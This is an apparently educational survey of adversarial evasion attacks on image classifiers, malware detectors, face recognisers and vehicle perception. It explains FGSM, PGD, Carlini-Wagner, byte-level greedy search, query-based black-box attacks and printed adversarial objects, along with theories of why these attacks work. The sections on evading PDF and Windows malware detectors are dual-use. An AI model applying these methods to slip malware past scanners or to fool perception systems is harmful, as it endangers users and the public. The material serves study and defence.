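# Adversarial examples against malware classifiers, face recognition and vehicle perception: why evasion works and how far it transfers

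## What an adversarial example is, and the systems it is used against

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misjudges it, without changing what the input is or does. For example, a model might label an altered photograph of a dog as an ostrich, or a malware scanner might pass an altered program that still steals passwords. Adversarial examples are part of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) counted more than 11,000 papers in this field on one preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. Attackers use adversarial examples for evasion, which means altering the inputs to a finished model, rather than for poisoning, which means tampering with the training itself through its data or the model's parameters.

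### Definition and the size of a change

Write x for the original input as a list of numbers, y for its true class and f(x) for the class that the model assigns. The attacker adds a perturbation δ:

x' = x + δ, with δ in an allowed set Δ

The attack succeeds if f(x') ≠ y while the true class of x' is still y. The second condition excludes changes to the true class, such as repainting a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, where the model's new output is correct. An untargeted attack can produce any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce the particular class the attacker has chosen.

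No program can check the true class of every candidate input, so researchers use a condition they can compute instead. For images, the usual condition is that δ is small. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) write this in *Beyond Vulnerabilities* as ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖ is some measure of the size of δ and ε is the perturbation budget. Three measures are common, and they can give conflicting results. The table applies them to an image of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1.

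| Measure | What it computes | Every pixel shifted by 0.01 | One pixel turned from black to white |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | largest single change | 0.01 | 1 |
| L2 | Euclidean length, √(Σδᵢ²) | 0.28 | 1 |
| L0 | number of elements changed | 784 | 1 |

The faint shift of the whole image is the smaller change under L∞ or L2, but by far the larger under L0. A value of ε therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which measure was used. None of the three matches human perception especially well either. Sliding a picture sideways by one pixel can produce a large L2 distance, though nobody would notice the change. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) acknowledges this limitation, uses all three measures because most earlier work had used one of them, and leaves the search for a better one to others.

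Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, regard it as a misconception that an adversarial example must be as close to the original as possible. An attacker who can make larger changes will do so, because an input that only just crosses the decision boundary may fail as soon as the defender adjusts the threshold. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest δ that changes the output, which is a sensible way to test how sensitive a network is.

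For malware, the size of a change matters little as long as the file still works. Nobody looks at a program's bytes, so even a large change can escape notice. One wrong byte can stop a program from running, while a large block of data that the program never uses leaves its behaviour unchanged. Biggio and Roli therefore define the set of allowed changes by what the application permits.

Distance can still measure effort. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked a detector of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper posted online in 2017. They only added content, because removing it tends to corrupt a PDF, and they counted each added keyword as one unit of distance. A budget of ten allowed ten added keywords, whether or not a reader could see the difference.

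### What the attacker may know

How hard it is to find a suitable δ depends heavily on the attacker's access to the target model, the model the attack is meant to fool. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its parameters, and can calculate how each change to the input will change the output. Few attackers outside a laboratory have this much access to a commercial product, but anyone has it to a model whose developer publishes the parameters. Defenders still simulate white-box attacks as a worst case.

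A black-box attack works without access to the model's parameters. An attacker with query access submits trial inputs and reads the outputs, as any customer of a cloud service can. If the output is a numerical score, the attacker can tell whether a change helped even when the verdict stays the same, which isn't possible with only a "malicious" or "benign" label. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) draws this distinction for malware models, and adds that almost any model can produce a score but deployed ones often reduce it to a verdict.

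The other black-box route is transfer. The attacker obtains or trains a surrogate model, computes the adversarial example on it, and tries it on the target. This may take no queries beyond the final attempt. Attackers can also combine the two routes, for instance by using the target's outputs to label the surrogate's training data. Biggio and colleagues did so with 100 PDF files, a fifth as many as in the target's training set, and their attacks worked only slightly less often than those computed with full knowledge of the target.

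Many papers also use the term gray-box for partial knowledge. Typically, the attacker knows the kind of model and the features it uses, but not its parameters or training data. The line between gray-box and black-box is blurry because, as Biggio and Roli point out, even a black-box attacker knows what the system is for and must have some idea of what it examines. For example, adding code that never runs achieves nothing against a malware detector that watches what a program does when it runs, however many queries the attacker makes.

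### Malware classifiers, face recognisers and vehicle perception

A malware classifier gives each file a score. In the older design, software first computes a fixed list of features from the file. For a Windows program, these might include its size, the system functions it calls and the statistics of its bytes. The PDF detector that Biggio and colleagues attacked counted how often each of about 100 structural keywords occurred. Other models skip this step and pass the raw bytes to a neural network. The product then blocks the file if its score is above a threshold. Harmless files vastly outnumber malicious ones on an ordinary computer, so developers often set the threshold high to keep false alarms rare, which makes it easier for a malicious file to score below it. An antivirus product usually also runs other checks, such as comparing files against lists of known malicious ones and monitoring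 running programs, and these may catch malware that the classifier misses.

Face recognition software finds the face in an image, crops and aligns it, and passes it to a neural network, which turns it into an embedding, a vector of often 128 or 512 numbers. The network is trained so that photographs of the same person produce vectors that are close together and photographs of different people produce vectors that are far apart. The system then measures the distance or angle between the new embedding and a stored one, and declares a match if they are close enough. A phone or a passport gate makes one such comparison to verify a claimed identity, while a search of a police database makes one for every face on file. Because the network produces a vector rather than choosing from a fixed list of names, it can handle people who were absent from its training data. An attacker may want the system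 to miss a match or to mistake the face for somebody else's. The attacker may change the pixels of a digital photograph or use something the person wears in front of the camera, which has to work despite changes in light, angle and pose.

A vehicle perception system takes in a continuous stream of data from cameras and, in many vehicles, from radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Neural networks search each frame for objects and output detections, each consisting of a box, a class such as "pedestrian" or "stop sign", and a confidence score. Further software discards weak detections, links the rest from frame to frame and combines evidence from different sensors. A planner then predicts how the surrounding objects will move and decides whether to brake, steer or continue. Some newer designs merge several of these stages into one network. An attack can make a detector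 miss an object, misclassify it or report one that is not there. This error may not affect how the vehicle drives, since a label that is wrong in a single frame may drop out during tracking or conflict with another sensor.

### Origins in spam filtering and image recognition

Evasion of learned classifiers began as a practical problem with e-mail. By 2004 spammers were padding their messages with innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described this as a game between a classifier and an adversary who incurs a penalty for each feature changed. The adversary looks for the set of changes with the lowest total penalty that gets a message past the filter, and gives up if that penalty exceeds the gain. A spammer in this game will not alter a message so far that it no longer helps to sell the product, and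 the same kind of constraint matters for malware. The paper also assumed that the adversary knew the filter completely. A year later *Adversarial Learning*, by Lowd and Meek, called that assumption unrealistic. It showed how an attacker could efficiently learn enough to defeat a linear filter, which adds up weighted features.

Nonlinear malware detectors can also be evaded, though they seemed resistant at first. Biggio and Roli recount that Šrndić and Laskov tested a nonlinear PDF detector in 2013 and found that their most aggressive evasion strategy, which was suited to linear classifiers, worked on only 0.025% of malicious files. The same year, Biggio and colleagues used the nonlinear model's own score to compute their changes and evaded such models with high probability. Their linear detector was even easier to evade, missing almost every malicious file after they added 5 to 10 keywords.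 *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks based on PDF files, credits Biggio and colleagues with first demonstrating that nonlinear malware detectors can be evaded.

Szegedy and colleagues found the same effect in December 2013 while trying to understand what deep networks learn. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's output. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected to see visible alterations to the object or its background. Instead, the changes were almost imperceptible, and they found one for every image they tried on every network they studied. Random noise was much less effective. Networks still classified about half of handwritten digits correctly under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, but classified none correctly under a distortion roughly one-sixteenth as large that was computed against the network.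 Szegedy and colleagues called these inputs "adversarial examples".

Biggio describes the two 2013 papers as parallel discoveries. He co-wrote one of them and so has a stake in that description, but their contents support it. One starts from spam and the arms race with attackers, and the other from the question of whether single units in a network carry meaning. This difference persists in the literature, where researchers working on images mostly study how small a change can be and still fool the classifier, while those working on malware study what an attacker can change at all.

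### Attack success rate and how it can mislead

The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of attempts that produce the error the attacker wants. *Optimizing Information Loss Towards Robust Neural Networks* (2020) follows the common practice for images of fixing the distance between the original and altered input, then counting the fraction of altered inputs that the model misclassifies. The success rate depends on the attacker's budget (how much the input may be changed), on the attacker's knowledge, and on whether any error counts or only a particular one. For a detector with a threshold, it also depends on the false-alarm rate. Biggio and colleagues fixed the false-alarm rate at 0.5% of harmless files and plotted the share of malicious files missed as the budget rose from 0 to 50 keywords. The value at zero is the share the detector missed without any attack.

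Many success rates are reported without that baseline. The formula in Guo and colleagues, for example, divides the number of successful adversarial examples by the total number, without excluding inputs the model already got wrong. This can matter a lot. Szegedy and colleagues computed adversarial examples from images of handwritten digits on a small neural network and fed them to a heavily constrained linear classifier. The classifier misclassified 21.1% of the adversarial examples and 21.2% of the same images before they were altered. The attack therefore added no errors overall, even though 21.1% could be read as its success rate.

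To avoid counting the model's existing errors as successes, an evaluation can attack only the inputs that the model already classifies correctly. Suppose a model classifies 80% of unaltered inputs correctly (its clean accuracy), and 60% of all inputs are still classified correctly after an untargeted attack (its robust accuracy). The naive success rate, which counts every misclassified input, is 40%. But the attack changed the result for only 20 of the 80 inputs in every hundred that the model had classified correctly, so its success rate on those inputs is 25%.

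Averages over several targets cause a separate problem, because they hide differences between the targets. When Szegedy and colleagues tried examples computed on another linear classifier against five other models, the error rates ran from 9.8% to 87.1%, with a mean of 39%. The highest rate came from a linear classifier that differed only in how strongly training penalized large weights, and the lowest came from a different type of model. An attack that always fools one scanner out of four and never fools the rest has an average success rate of 25%, the same as an attack that works a quarter of the time on each. Only separate figures for each target would show that one scanner has no protection against the first attack and the other three are not vulnerable to it.

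## How an attack computes the change to make

An attacker usually finds δ by treating the search as an optimization problem. When developers train a model, they adjust its parameters to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input to raise the loss:

maximize L(x + δ, y) over all δ in Δ

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues argued that earlier attacks were different ways of trying to solve this one problem. None is certain to find the best solution for a neural network, because the loss has many separate peaks. A failed attack therefore doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists.

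The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the true class. A correct answer can have a higher loss than a wrong one. If the model gives the true class 0.4 and two others 0.3 each, it is right and the loss is 0.92, but if it gives the true class 0.45 and one other class 0.55, it is wrong and the loss is only 0.80. Many attacks therefore lower the margin instead, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The model misclassifies the input when the margin falls below zero.

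In a targeted attack, the attacker lowers the loss computed for the chosen wrong class. Guo and colleagues use a more general objective, the difference between the model's outputs before and after the change. It also applies to models that output something other than a class, such as a face embedding.

### An example with three features

Take a classifier with three input features, such as the brightness of three pixels, each between 0 and 1. It computes a score s = w·x + b and chooses the first class if s is positive and the second if s is negative. Let w = (1.5, −2, 0.5), b = −0.6 and x = (1.0, 0.2, 0.4). Then

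s = 1.5 × 1.0 − 2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.7

and the model correctly chooses the first class.

Suppose the attacker may change each feature by up to 0.2. Lowering a feature with a positive weight reduces the score, and so does raising a feature with a negative weight. The best move is therefore to shift every feature by the full 0.2 against the sign of its weight, which gives x' = (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) and

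s = 1.2 − 0.8 + 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.1

The model now chooses the second class. Each feature contributed 0.2 times the absolute value of its weight to the drop, so the total drop was 0.2 × (1.5 + 2 + 0.5) = 0.8. In general, the largest possible drop under an L∞ budget is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This sum grows with the number of features, so inputs with thousands of features need only a tiny change to each one.

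The direction of the change matters as much as its size. Moving each of the three features up or down by 0.2 gives eight possible changes, and only this one flips the decision. The next best leaves the score at 0.1.

The smallest change that brings the score to zero depends on how the attacker measures size:

| Measure | Change to the three features | Size |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (−0.175, +0.175, −0.175) | 0.175 |
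| L2 | (−0.16, +0.22, −0.05) | 0.27 |
| L0 | (0, +0.35, 0) | one feature |

The L2 solution moves each feature in proportion to its weight, and the length of the change is 0.7 divided by the length of w (2.55), or about 0.27. The L0 solution changes only the second feature because it has the largest weight. Changing only the third feature would not work, since it would have to fall by 1.4, which would take it far below the minimum of 0.

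### The fast gradient sign method

A neural network has no single weight for each feature, but the input gradient serves the same purpose. It lists how fast the loss would change if each part of the input changed slightly. An attacker with the parameters can compute it by backpropagation, the procedure that also computes gradients in training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used it in the fast gradient sign method:

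x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The attacker computes one gradient, keeps only the sign of each element, and changes each feature by ε in the direction of its sign. The magnitudes don't matter under an L∞ budget, because each feature can change by up to ε regardless of how much the others change.

In the three-feature example, the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), which starts at 0.40. Its gradient is about (−0.50, +0.66, −0.17), with signs (−, +, −). Moving each feature by 0.2 in the direction of its sign gives the same x' as before and raises the loss to 0.74. For a linear model like this one, the method finds the best possible change.

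Goodfellow and colleagues tested the linear case on a model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε = 0.25, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. At the same ε, a neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. A change of a quarter of the brightness range is easy to see, although people can still read the digits.

### Projected gradient descent

A gradient describes the loss only near the point where the attacker computed it. In a network, the best direction may change along the way, so one large step can miss examples that several small ones would find. Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient after each step:

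1. Start at x or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the input gradient and take a small step of size α along its signs.
3. If any feature is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to that limit. This is the projection. Also move back any feature outside its valid range.
4. Repeat from step 2.

With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the score in the example falls from 0.7 to 0.3 after one step and to −0.1 after two. A third step would move the input to (0.7, 0.5, 0.1), but the projection returns it to (0.8, 0.4, 0.2). PGD does no better here than a single step of size ε, because the gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere.

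The extra steps matter more for a network trained to resist attack. Mądry and colleagues tested one on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, allowing each colour value to change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. The fast gradient sign method reduced this to 56.1%, seven steps of PGD to 50.0% and twenty steps to 45.8%. Testing with only the single-step attack would have overestimated the network's robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

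Random starting points help the attacker avoid a poor local peak. On a similarly trained network for handwritten digits, one run of 40 steps left 93.2% of the images correctly classified, while 20 runs of 100 steps left 89.3%. Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but with similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. They had experimental evidence but no proof, and they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist.

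### The Carlini-Wagner attack

PGD looks for the greatest loss within a fixed budget. The attack that Carlini and Wagner introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen class. Its L2 version minimizes

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

where f(x') = max(highest score of any other class − score of the target class, −κ)

The first term keeps the change small. With κ = 0, the second term is positive while any other class scores higher than the target class, and zero otherwise. The constant c sets their relative weight.

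In the three-feature example, the target is the second class and f equals s while s is positive. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives δ = −(c/2)w, which makes the new score 0.7 − 3.25c. With c = 0.1, the score falls only to 0.375 and the attack fails. At c ≈ 0.215, the score reaches zero and the change has the L2 length of 0.27 given in the table. In a network, a c much larger than necessary tends to produce larger changes, because the first steps reduce f regardless of distance. The attack therefore searches for the smallest c that works. In their comparison of objectives, Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps in each, whereas the fast gradient sign method needs one gradient.

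A positive κ requires the target class to win by a margin. With κ = 0.5, the example needs a change of length 0.47 instead of 0.27. The larger change can be worthwhile when the attacker plans to try the result on a different model.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f on handwritten digits and found that the choice had a large effect. One form of the attack succeeded for 44% of randomly chosen targets when they computed the margin from the network's final probabilities, and for all of them when they used the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. This is probably because a confident network's probabilities hardly change when the input changes slightly, so their gradients are of little use to the attacker.

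The attack also has to produce a valid image. Carlini and Wagner wrote each pixel as ½(tanh v + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimized v. They then rounded the pixels to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file. When rounding undid a very small perturbation, they adjusted pixels one at a time until the attack worked again.

Two other methods produce the remaining small changes in the table. DeepFool, an older attack described in the same paper, treats the network as linear, moves the input towards the nearest boundary and repeats until the class changes. On a linear model, its first step is the L2 solution. For L0, Carlini and Wagner ran their L2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixels that had little effect. In the example, this would freeze the third feature, then the first, and change only the second, by 0.35.

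### Greedy search over bytes

These methods assume the attacker can change a feature by any small amount. A byte in a file has only 256 possible values, and neighbouring values can mean unrelated things. The attacker also has little reason to keep the change to each byte small, since the size of a change to a file is usually measured by how many bytes differ.

An attacker can't try every combination of byte changes, because a stretch of 1,000 bytes allows 255,000 single-byte changes and more than 32 billion two-byte changes. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) uses a greedy coordinate search, adapted from a method for attacking language models. The search uses the gradient to rank positions by how much effect a change there should have, then tries replacement values at the top-ranked positions and runs the model on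 each candidate. It keeps the best candidate and repeats the process from there. The attacker can limit the search to positions that don't affect how the file works.

Suppose the three features can take only the values 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The second feature has the steepest gradient, so the search tries it first. Changing it from 0.2 to 1 reduces the score to −0.9, and the attack ends after one replacement. The attack has to run the model on each candidate because the gradient predicts the effect of a small change, and replacing a byte can be a large change. A greedy search can still miss two changes that work only in combination.

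### Query attacks that use scores

An attacker without the parameters can't compute the gradient but can estimate it from the model's outputs. If lowering the first feature by 0.1 reduces the score from 0.7 to 0.55, its weight must be 1.5. Two more queries reveal the other weights. This approach takes too many queries for photographs, because a colour image of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 values. Attackers instead test random directions that change many pixels at once and combine the results into an estimated gradient. They can save further queries by reusing earlier estimates and assuming that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients.

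The main alternative is random search, which *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) likens to hill-climbing. The attacker tries a random change and keeps it only if the margin falls. Square Attack, a widely used example, changes square patches of the image. Attacks of both kinds have a query budget and a perturbation budget. Under the definition in *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), the attacker has to find a misclassified input within both.

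An attack can need few queries against a model with no special defence. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, ran Square Attack on all 9,498 CIFAR-10 test images that a standard network classified correctly. It succeeded on every image, with a median of 67 queries and a mean of 147. Their own attack, which trains a small network on the results of earlier queries and uses it to choose what to try next, reduced the median to 50 and the mean to 107.

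Another test used a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Square Attack succeeded on 99.6% of the images with a mean of 221 queries. SimBA, an older random search, succeeded on 84.8% with a mean of 1,567, but this mean leaves out the images on which it failed. Counting each failure as the permitted maximum of 10,000 queries would raise the mean to about 2,850.

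Query counts also vary with the set-up. Square Attack took about 2,200 steps on ImageNet in *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025), which used a different set of images and compared methods with different objectives and stopping rules. *STROKE* (2026) reports high success within a few thousand queries for an attack that alters about 1% or 2% of the image's area. A realistic range for score-based attacks on undefended image classifiers is therefore dozens to a few thousand queries per image.

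### Query attacks that use only the decision

If the model returns only a class, its output changes only when the input crosses a decision boundary, so attackers search near that boundary. An early method, Boundary Attack, starts from an input that the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original input in random steps while keeping it misclassified.

Later attacks search over directions. In *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) define g(θ) as the distance from x to the boundary in the direction θ, and look for the direction that makes it smallest. (They call this function f, but f is used above for the Carlini-Wagner objective.) The attacker can measure g by binary search. In the example, raising only the second feature by 0.4 flips the class, but raising it by 0.3 does not, so the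 boundary lies between the two. Each further query halves that interval.

The attacker can test a new direction with one query by tilting the current direction slightly and going the same distance as before. A full binary search for every direction would use too many queries. If the class still flips, the boundary is no farther away in the new direction. In the example, the attacker has found the boundary at 0.35 along the second feature. Tilting the direction a little towards lowering the first feature gives a score of about −0.05 at the same distance, so this direction is better. Tilting it the other way leaves the score positive. The attacker sees only the class, but that is enough to tell which tilt helps, and many such tests together give an approximate gradient of g.

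Hiding the scores means an attack needs more queries, but doesn't prevent it. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that the strongest score-based attacks need dozens of queries, while decision-based attacks, which don't use scores, need thousands. The number of queries also depends on the starting direction. According to *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), existing attacks often start in directions where the decision boundary is far away, and these are hard to improve with fewer than 100 queries. An attacker who has a surrogate model can use its gradients to choose a better starting direction.

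### Physical objects and changing viewpoints

An attacker who alters a physical object doesn't control the exact numbers that reach the model, because they depend on the angle, distance, lighting, camera and printer. In the three-feature example, x' = (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) gives a score of −0.1. If the light is 25% brighter, all three values rise by 25%, the score becomes +0.025 and the attack fails. If the brightness varies evenly between 25% below and 25% above normal, the attack works in 90% of conditions. Changing each feature by 0.21 instead of 0.2 would make it work in all of them.

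Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, built this variation into the optimization. Their method, expectation over transformation, uses a range T of possible transformations, each written t. For a targeted attack with target class y', it maximizes

average over t in T of [ log P(y' | t(x')) − λ · d(t(x'), t(x)) ]

The first part is the log-probability of the target class after the transformation. The second penalizes visible differences, where d measures perceived colour difference and λ sets the penalty's weight. At each step, the attacker draws a random sample of transformations, averages their gradients and updates x'. For a solid object, x' is the colour pattern on its surface and t produces an image of the object from some viewpoint. Once the viewpoint and lighting are fixed, each pixel in that image is a weighted sum of points on the surface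 plus a constant, so the attacker can compute the gradient with respect to the surface colours.

Athalye and colleagues tested the method on Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, with access to its parameters. They first altered 1,000 flat images and applied 1,000 random combinations of rotation, scaling, shifting, brightness and noise to each. On average, the model classified the results as the target class 96.4% of the time. For 200 simulated three-dimensional objects, the average was 83.4%, with much wider variation between objects. The model classified the unaltered simulated objects correctly only 68.8% of the time, but it almost never assigned them to the target class, so its ordinary errors don't explain the result.

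They then printed two objects in colour, a turtle with "rifle" as the target and a baseball with "espresso". The optimization included camera noise, changes in lighting and errors in the printed colours. They took 100 photographs of each object from different viewpoints:

| Object | Target class | Another wrong class | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

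The model correctly classified unaltered prints of both objects in every photograph, so the altered surfaces caused these errors. The experiment showed that an adversarial object can fool a classifier from many angles, but it did not measure how often such attacks would succeed against a deployed system. Athalye and colleagues had full access to the model, printed only two objects and chose the viewpoints by hand as they walked around the objects. The optimization also covered a narrow range of camera distances, with the farthest only 1.2 times the nearest. The method offers no guarantee outside the chosen range of conditions, and widening that range generally requires a larger and more visible change.

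## Why small changes can flip a decision

Gradient methods find adversarial examples, but they don't explain why so many exist or why they lie so close to ordinary inputs. Researchers have proposed explanations based on the geometry of inputs with many values, on what a model learns and how it stores that information, and on the amount of data or the model size needed for robustness. None of these explanations yet accounts for every case.

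### Many tiny effects in high dimension

Early accounts attributed adversarial examples to the extreme nonlinearity of neural networks. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described this as the generally accepted explanation.

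As in the three-feature example, the largest drop in a linear model's score under an L∞ budget is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A common input for an ImageNet classifier is 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values between 0 and 1. Let a be the average absolute weight, and let ε be 1/255, one brightness level in an ordinary image file. The largest drop is then

150,528 × a × 1/255 ≈ 590a

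Turning one average value from 0 to 1 would change the score by only a. Random noise of the same size as the attack is far weaker because most of its effects cancel. If all the weights have the same size and each value moves up or down by 1/255 at random, the score typically changes by about 1.5a. The attack is about 388 times as strong, the square root of the number of values (150,528).

High dimension isn't enough by itself, though. Suppose a linear classifier labels an image light or dark by whether its average brightness exceeds 0.5. An image with an average of 0.7 must darken by 0.2 on average to change the decision, whether it has 100 values or 150,528. More generally, *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that changing each feature by 2|w·x| / Σ|wᵢ| in the right direction turns the score w·x into its negative, so a small change is enough only if the score is small compared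 with the sum of the absolute weights. This happens when positive and negative contributions mostly cancel on ordinary inputs. The linear account doesn't explain why training should produce weights like that.

The linearity explanation predicts that simple linear models will be vulnerable too, and that a single gradient step will often be enough to flip a decision. The results of the fast gradient sign method fit both predictions. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) shows theoretically that, in networks with random weights, a small step along the gradient reverses the sign of the output with high probability. These networks haven't been trained, so at least some sensitivity to small changes doesn't come from the training data.

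The main objection is that real networks aren't linear. Many use units called ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network is exactly linear within each of a huge number of small regions, and its slope changes at the borders between them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its fast-gradient-sign version lie in different regions, and that the path between them tends to cross more borders than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation's basic assumption. That conclusion seems too strong, because the slope may change very little at each border and Goodfellow's argument needs only approximate linearity.

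Comparing single-step and multi-step attacks measures more directly how close a network is to linear, because extra steps would gain an attacker nothing if it were exactly linear. Twenty steps of PGD fooled Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network on noticeably more images than one large step did, so the linear approximation found many adversarial examples on that network but missed others.

### Patterns that people do not use

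*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that the sensitivity comes from the data. Images contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the correct class on new images but that a small change can reverse. People don't use these patterns, but training a network only for accuracy doesn't prevent it from using them. On this account, a perturbation that makes a network classify a dog as a cat adds a pattern that occurs more often in pictures of cats.

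They tested the idea by training a network on images that looked mislabelled:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a target class, such as "cat".
2. Compute a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network output "cat".
3. Label the altered image "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Do the same for the whole training set and train a new network on the result.
5. Test the new network on unaltered images with their correct labels.

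On CIFAR-10, the new network classified 63.3% of the test images correctly when the target classes were random, compared with 10% for guessing and about 95% for normal training. It could not have done this if the perturbations were meaningless. In a harder version, each class had a fixed wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible dog in a dog image would give the same wrong label to every dog in the test set. The new network still classified 43.7% of the test images correctly.

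The result doesn't apply to every adversarial example. In a reply published the same year, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran changed the attack to fool one network without pushing other networks towards the target class. A new network trained on these images with their target labels did not learn to classify ordinary images, so the perturbations contained no generally predictive pattern. Nakkiran also constructed a task whose data had no non-robust features. Networks trained on a limited number of samples, some mislabelled, still had adversarial examples.

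In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues questioned how useful the patterns are. They looked at methods that learn from images without class labels, such as by filling in hidden parts of a picture or recognizing that two altered images come from the same picture. Non-robust features were much less useful for these tasks than for supervised classification, while robust features kept more of their value. This doesn't contradict the 63.3%, which measures how well the patterns predict labels, but it suggests that many of them are shortcuts for that one task and carry little other information about the contents of an image.

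The same explanation fits the linear PDF malware detector that Biggio and colleagues evaded by adding a handful of keywords. That is too few changes for the evasion to depend on thousands of tiny effects adding up. More likely, it worked because some keywords are more common in harmless files. Those keywords help classify ordinary PDFs, but adding them to a malicious PDF doesn't make it harmless.

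### Errors under random noise

A model that makes even rare mistakes under random noise probably has an error close to the original image. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) made this argument in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. Suppose someone adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every value of an image, and the model misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies. If the decision boundary is flat, only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part also has standard deviation σ. The L2 distance from the original image to the boundary is therefore

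d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function.

Suppose an image has 150,528 values, the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.1, and the model misclassifies μ = 1% of noisy copies. The distance d to the nearest error is then 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23. The noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39, so a typical noisy copy is about 170 times as far from the image as the nearest error. Even if the model misclassified only one noisy copy in a billion, the nearest error would be only 0.60 away.

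Ford and colleagues reported that this prediction was close to the distances at which attacks found errors in image classifiers. Training on noisy images also improved resistance to small adversarial perturbations, and adversarial training reduced errors under noise. We would expect both results if the two kinds of error have the same source.

Real boundaries may be curved, in which case the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees that at least half of the noisy copies are within d of an error, but guarantees nothing about the original image. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* points out that such arguments explain why adversarial examples are widespread but not why an attacker can find them so easily. They also assume that the model makes errors under noise without explaining why.

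### Too little data or too small a model

A robust classifier may exist even though ordinary training doesn't find it. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a case that can be analysed exactly. Each input belongs to one of two classes and consists of its class's centre plus random noise. One centre is a list of +1s and −1s, and the other is the same list with every sign reversed.

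Suppose each input has 150,528 features and the noise in each feature has a standard deviation of 10. A simple linear classifier can use the average of its training examples as its weights, after reversing the signs of those from the second class. Trained on one example, it misclassifies fewer than one in 10,000 new inputs, because the noise cancels over so many features. But an attacker who can change each feature by 0.5 defeats it almost every time. A typical input scores about 1 per feature, and the attack can lower that by about 4 because the noise in the training example makes the weights large. Averaging 30 examples removes much of this noise, so the attack lowers the score by only about 0.84 per feature and the classifier gets about 99.9% of attacked inputs right.

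Schmidt and colleagues proved that this gap isn't specific to averaging. If the noise is about as large as one-example learning can tolerate, any method needs a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of the number of features. They also found that robust accuracy on real image datasets rose as they added training images. The amount needed depends on the data and the type of model. In a second example, where every feature was either +1 or −1, rounding each altered feature to the nearer value undid the attack, so the extra data was unnecessary.

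Bubeck and Sellke (2021) made a similar argument about model size in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. They considered N training examples with d values each and labels that contain some random error. A model needs roughly N parameters to fit all the labels, but roughly N × d to fit them smoothly. A smooth model has a low Lipschitz constant, which is the fastest rate at which the output can change as the input changes. If a model fits the labels with p parameters, and p is below N × d, this constant must be at least about √(Nd/p), leaving aside constant and logarithmic factors.

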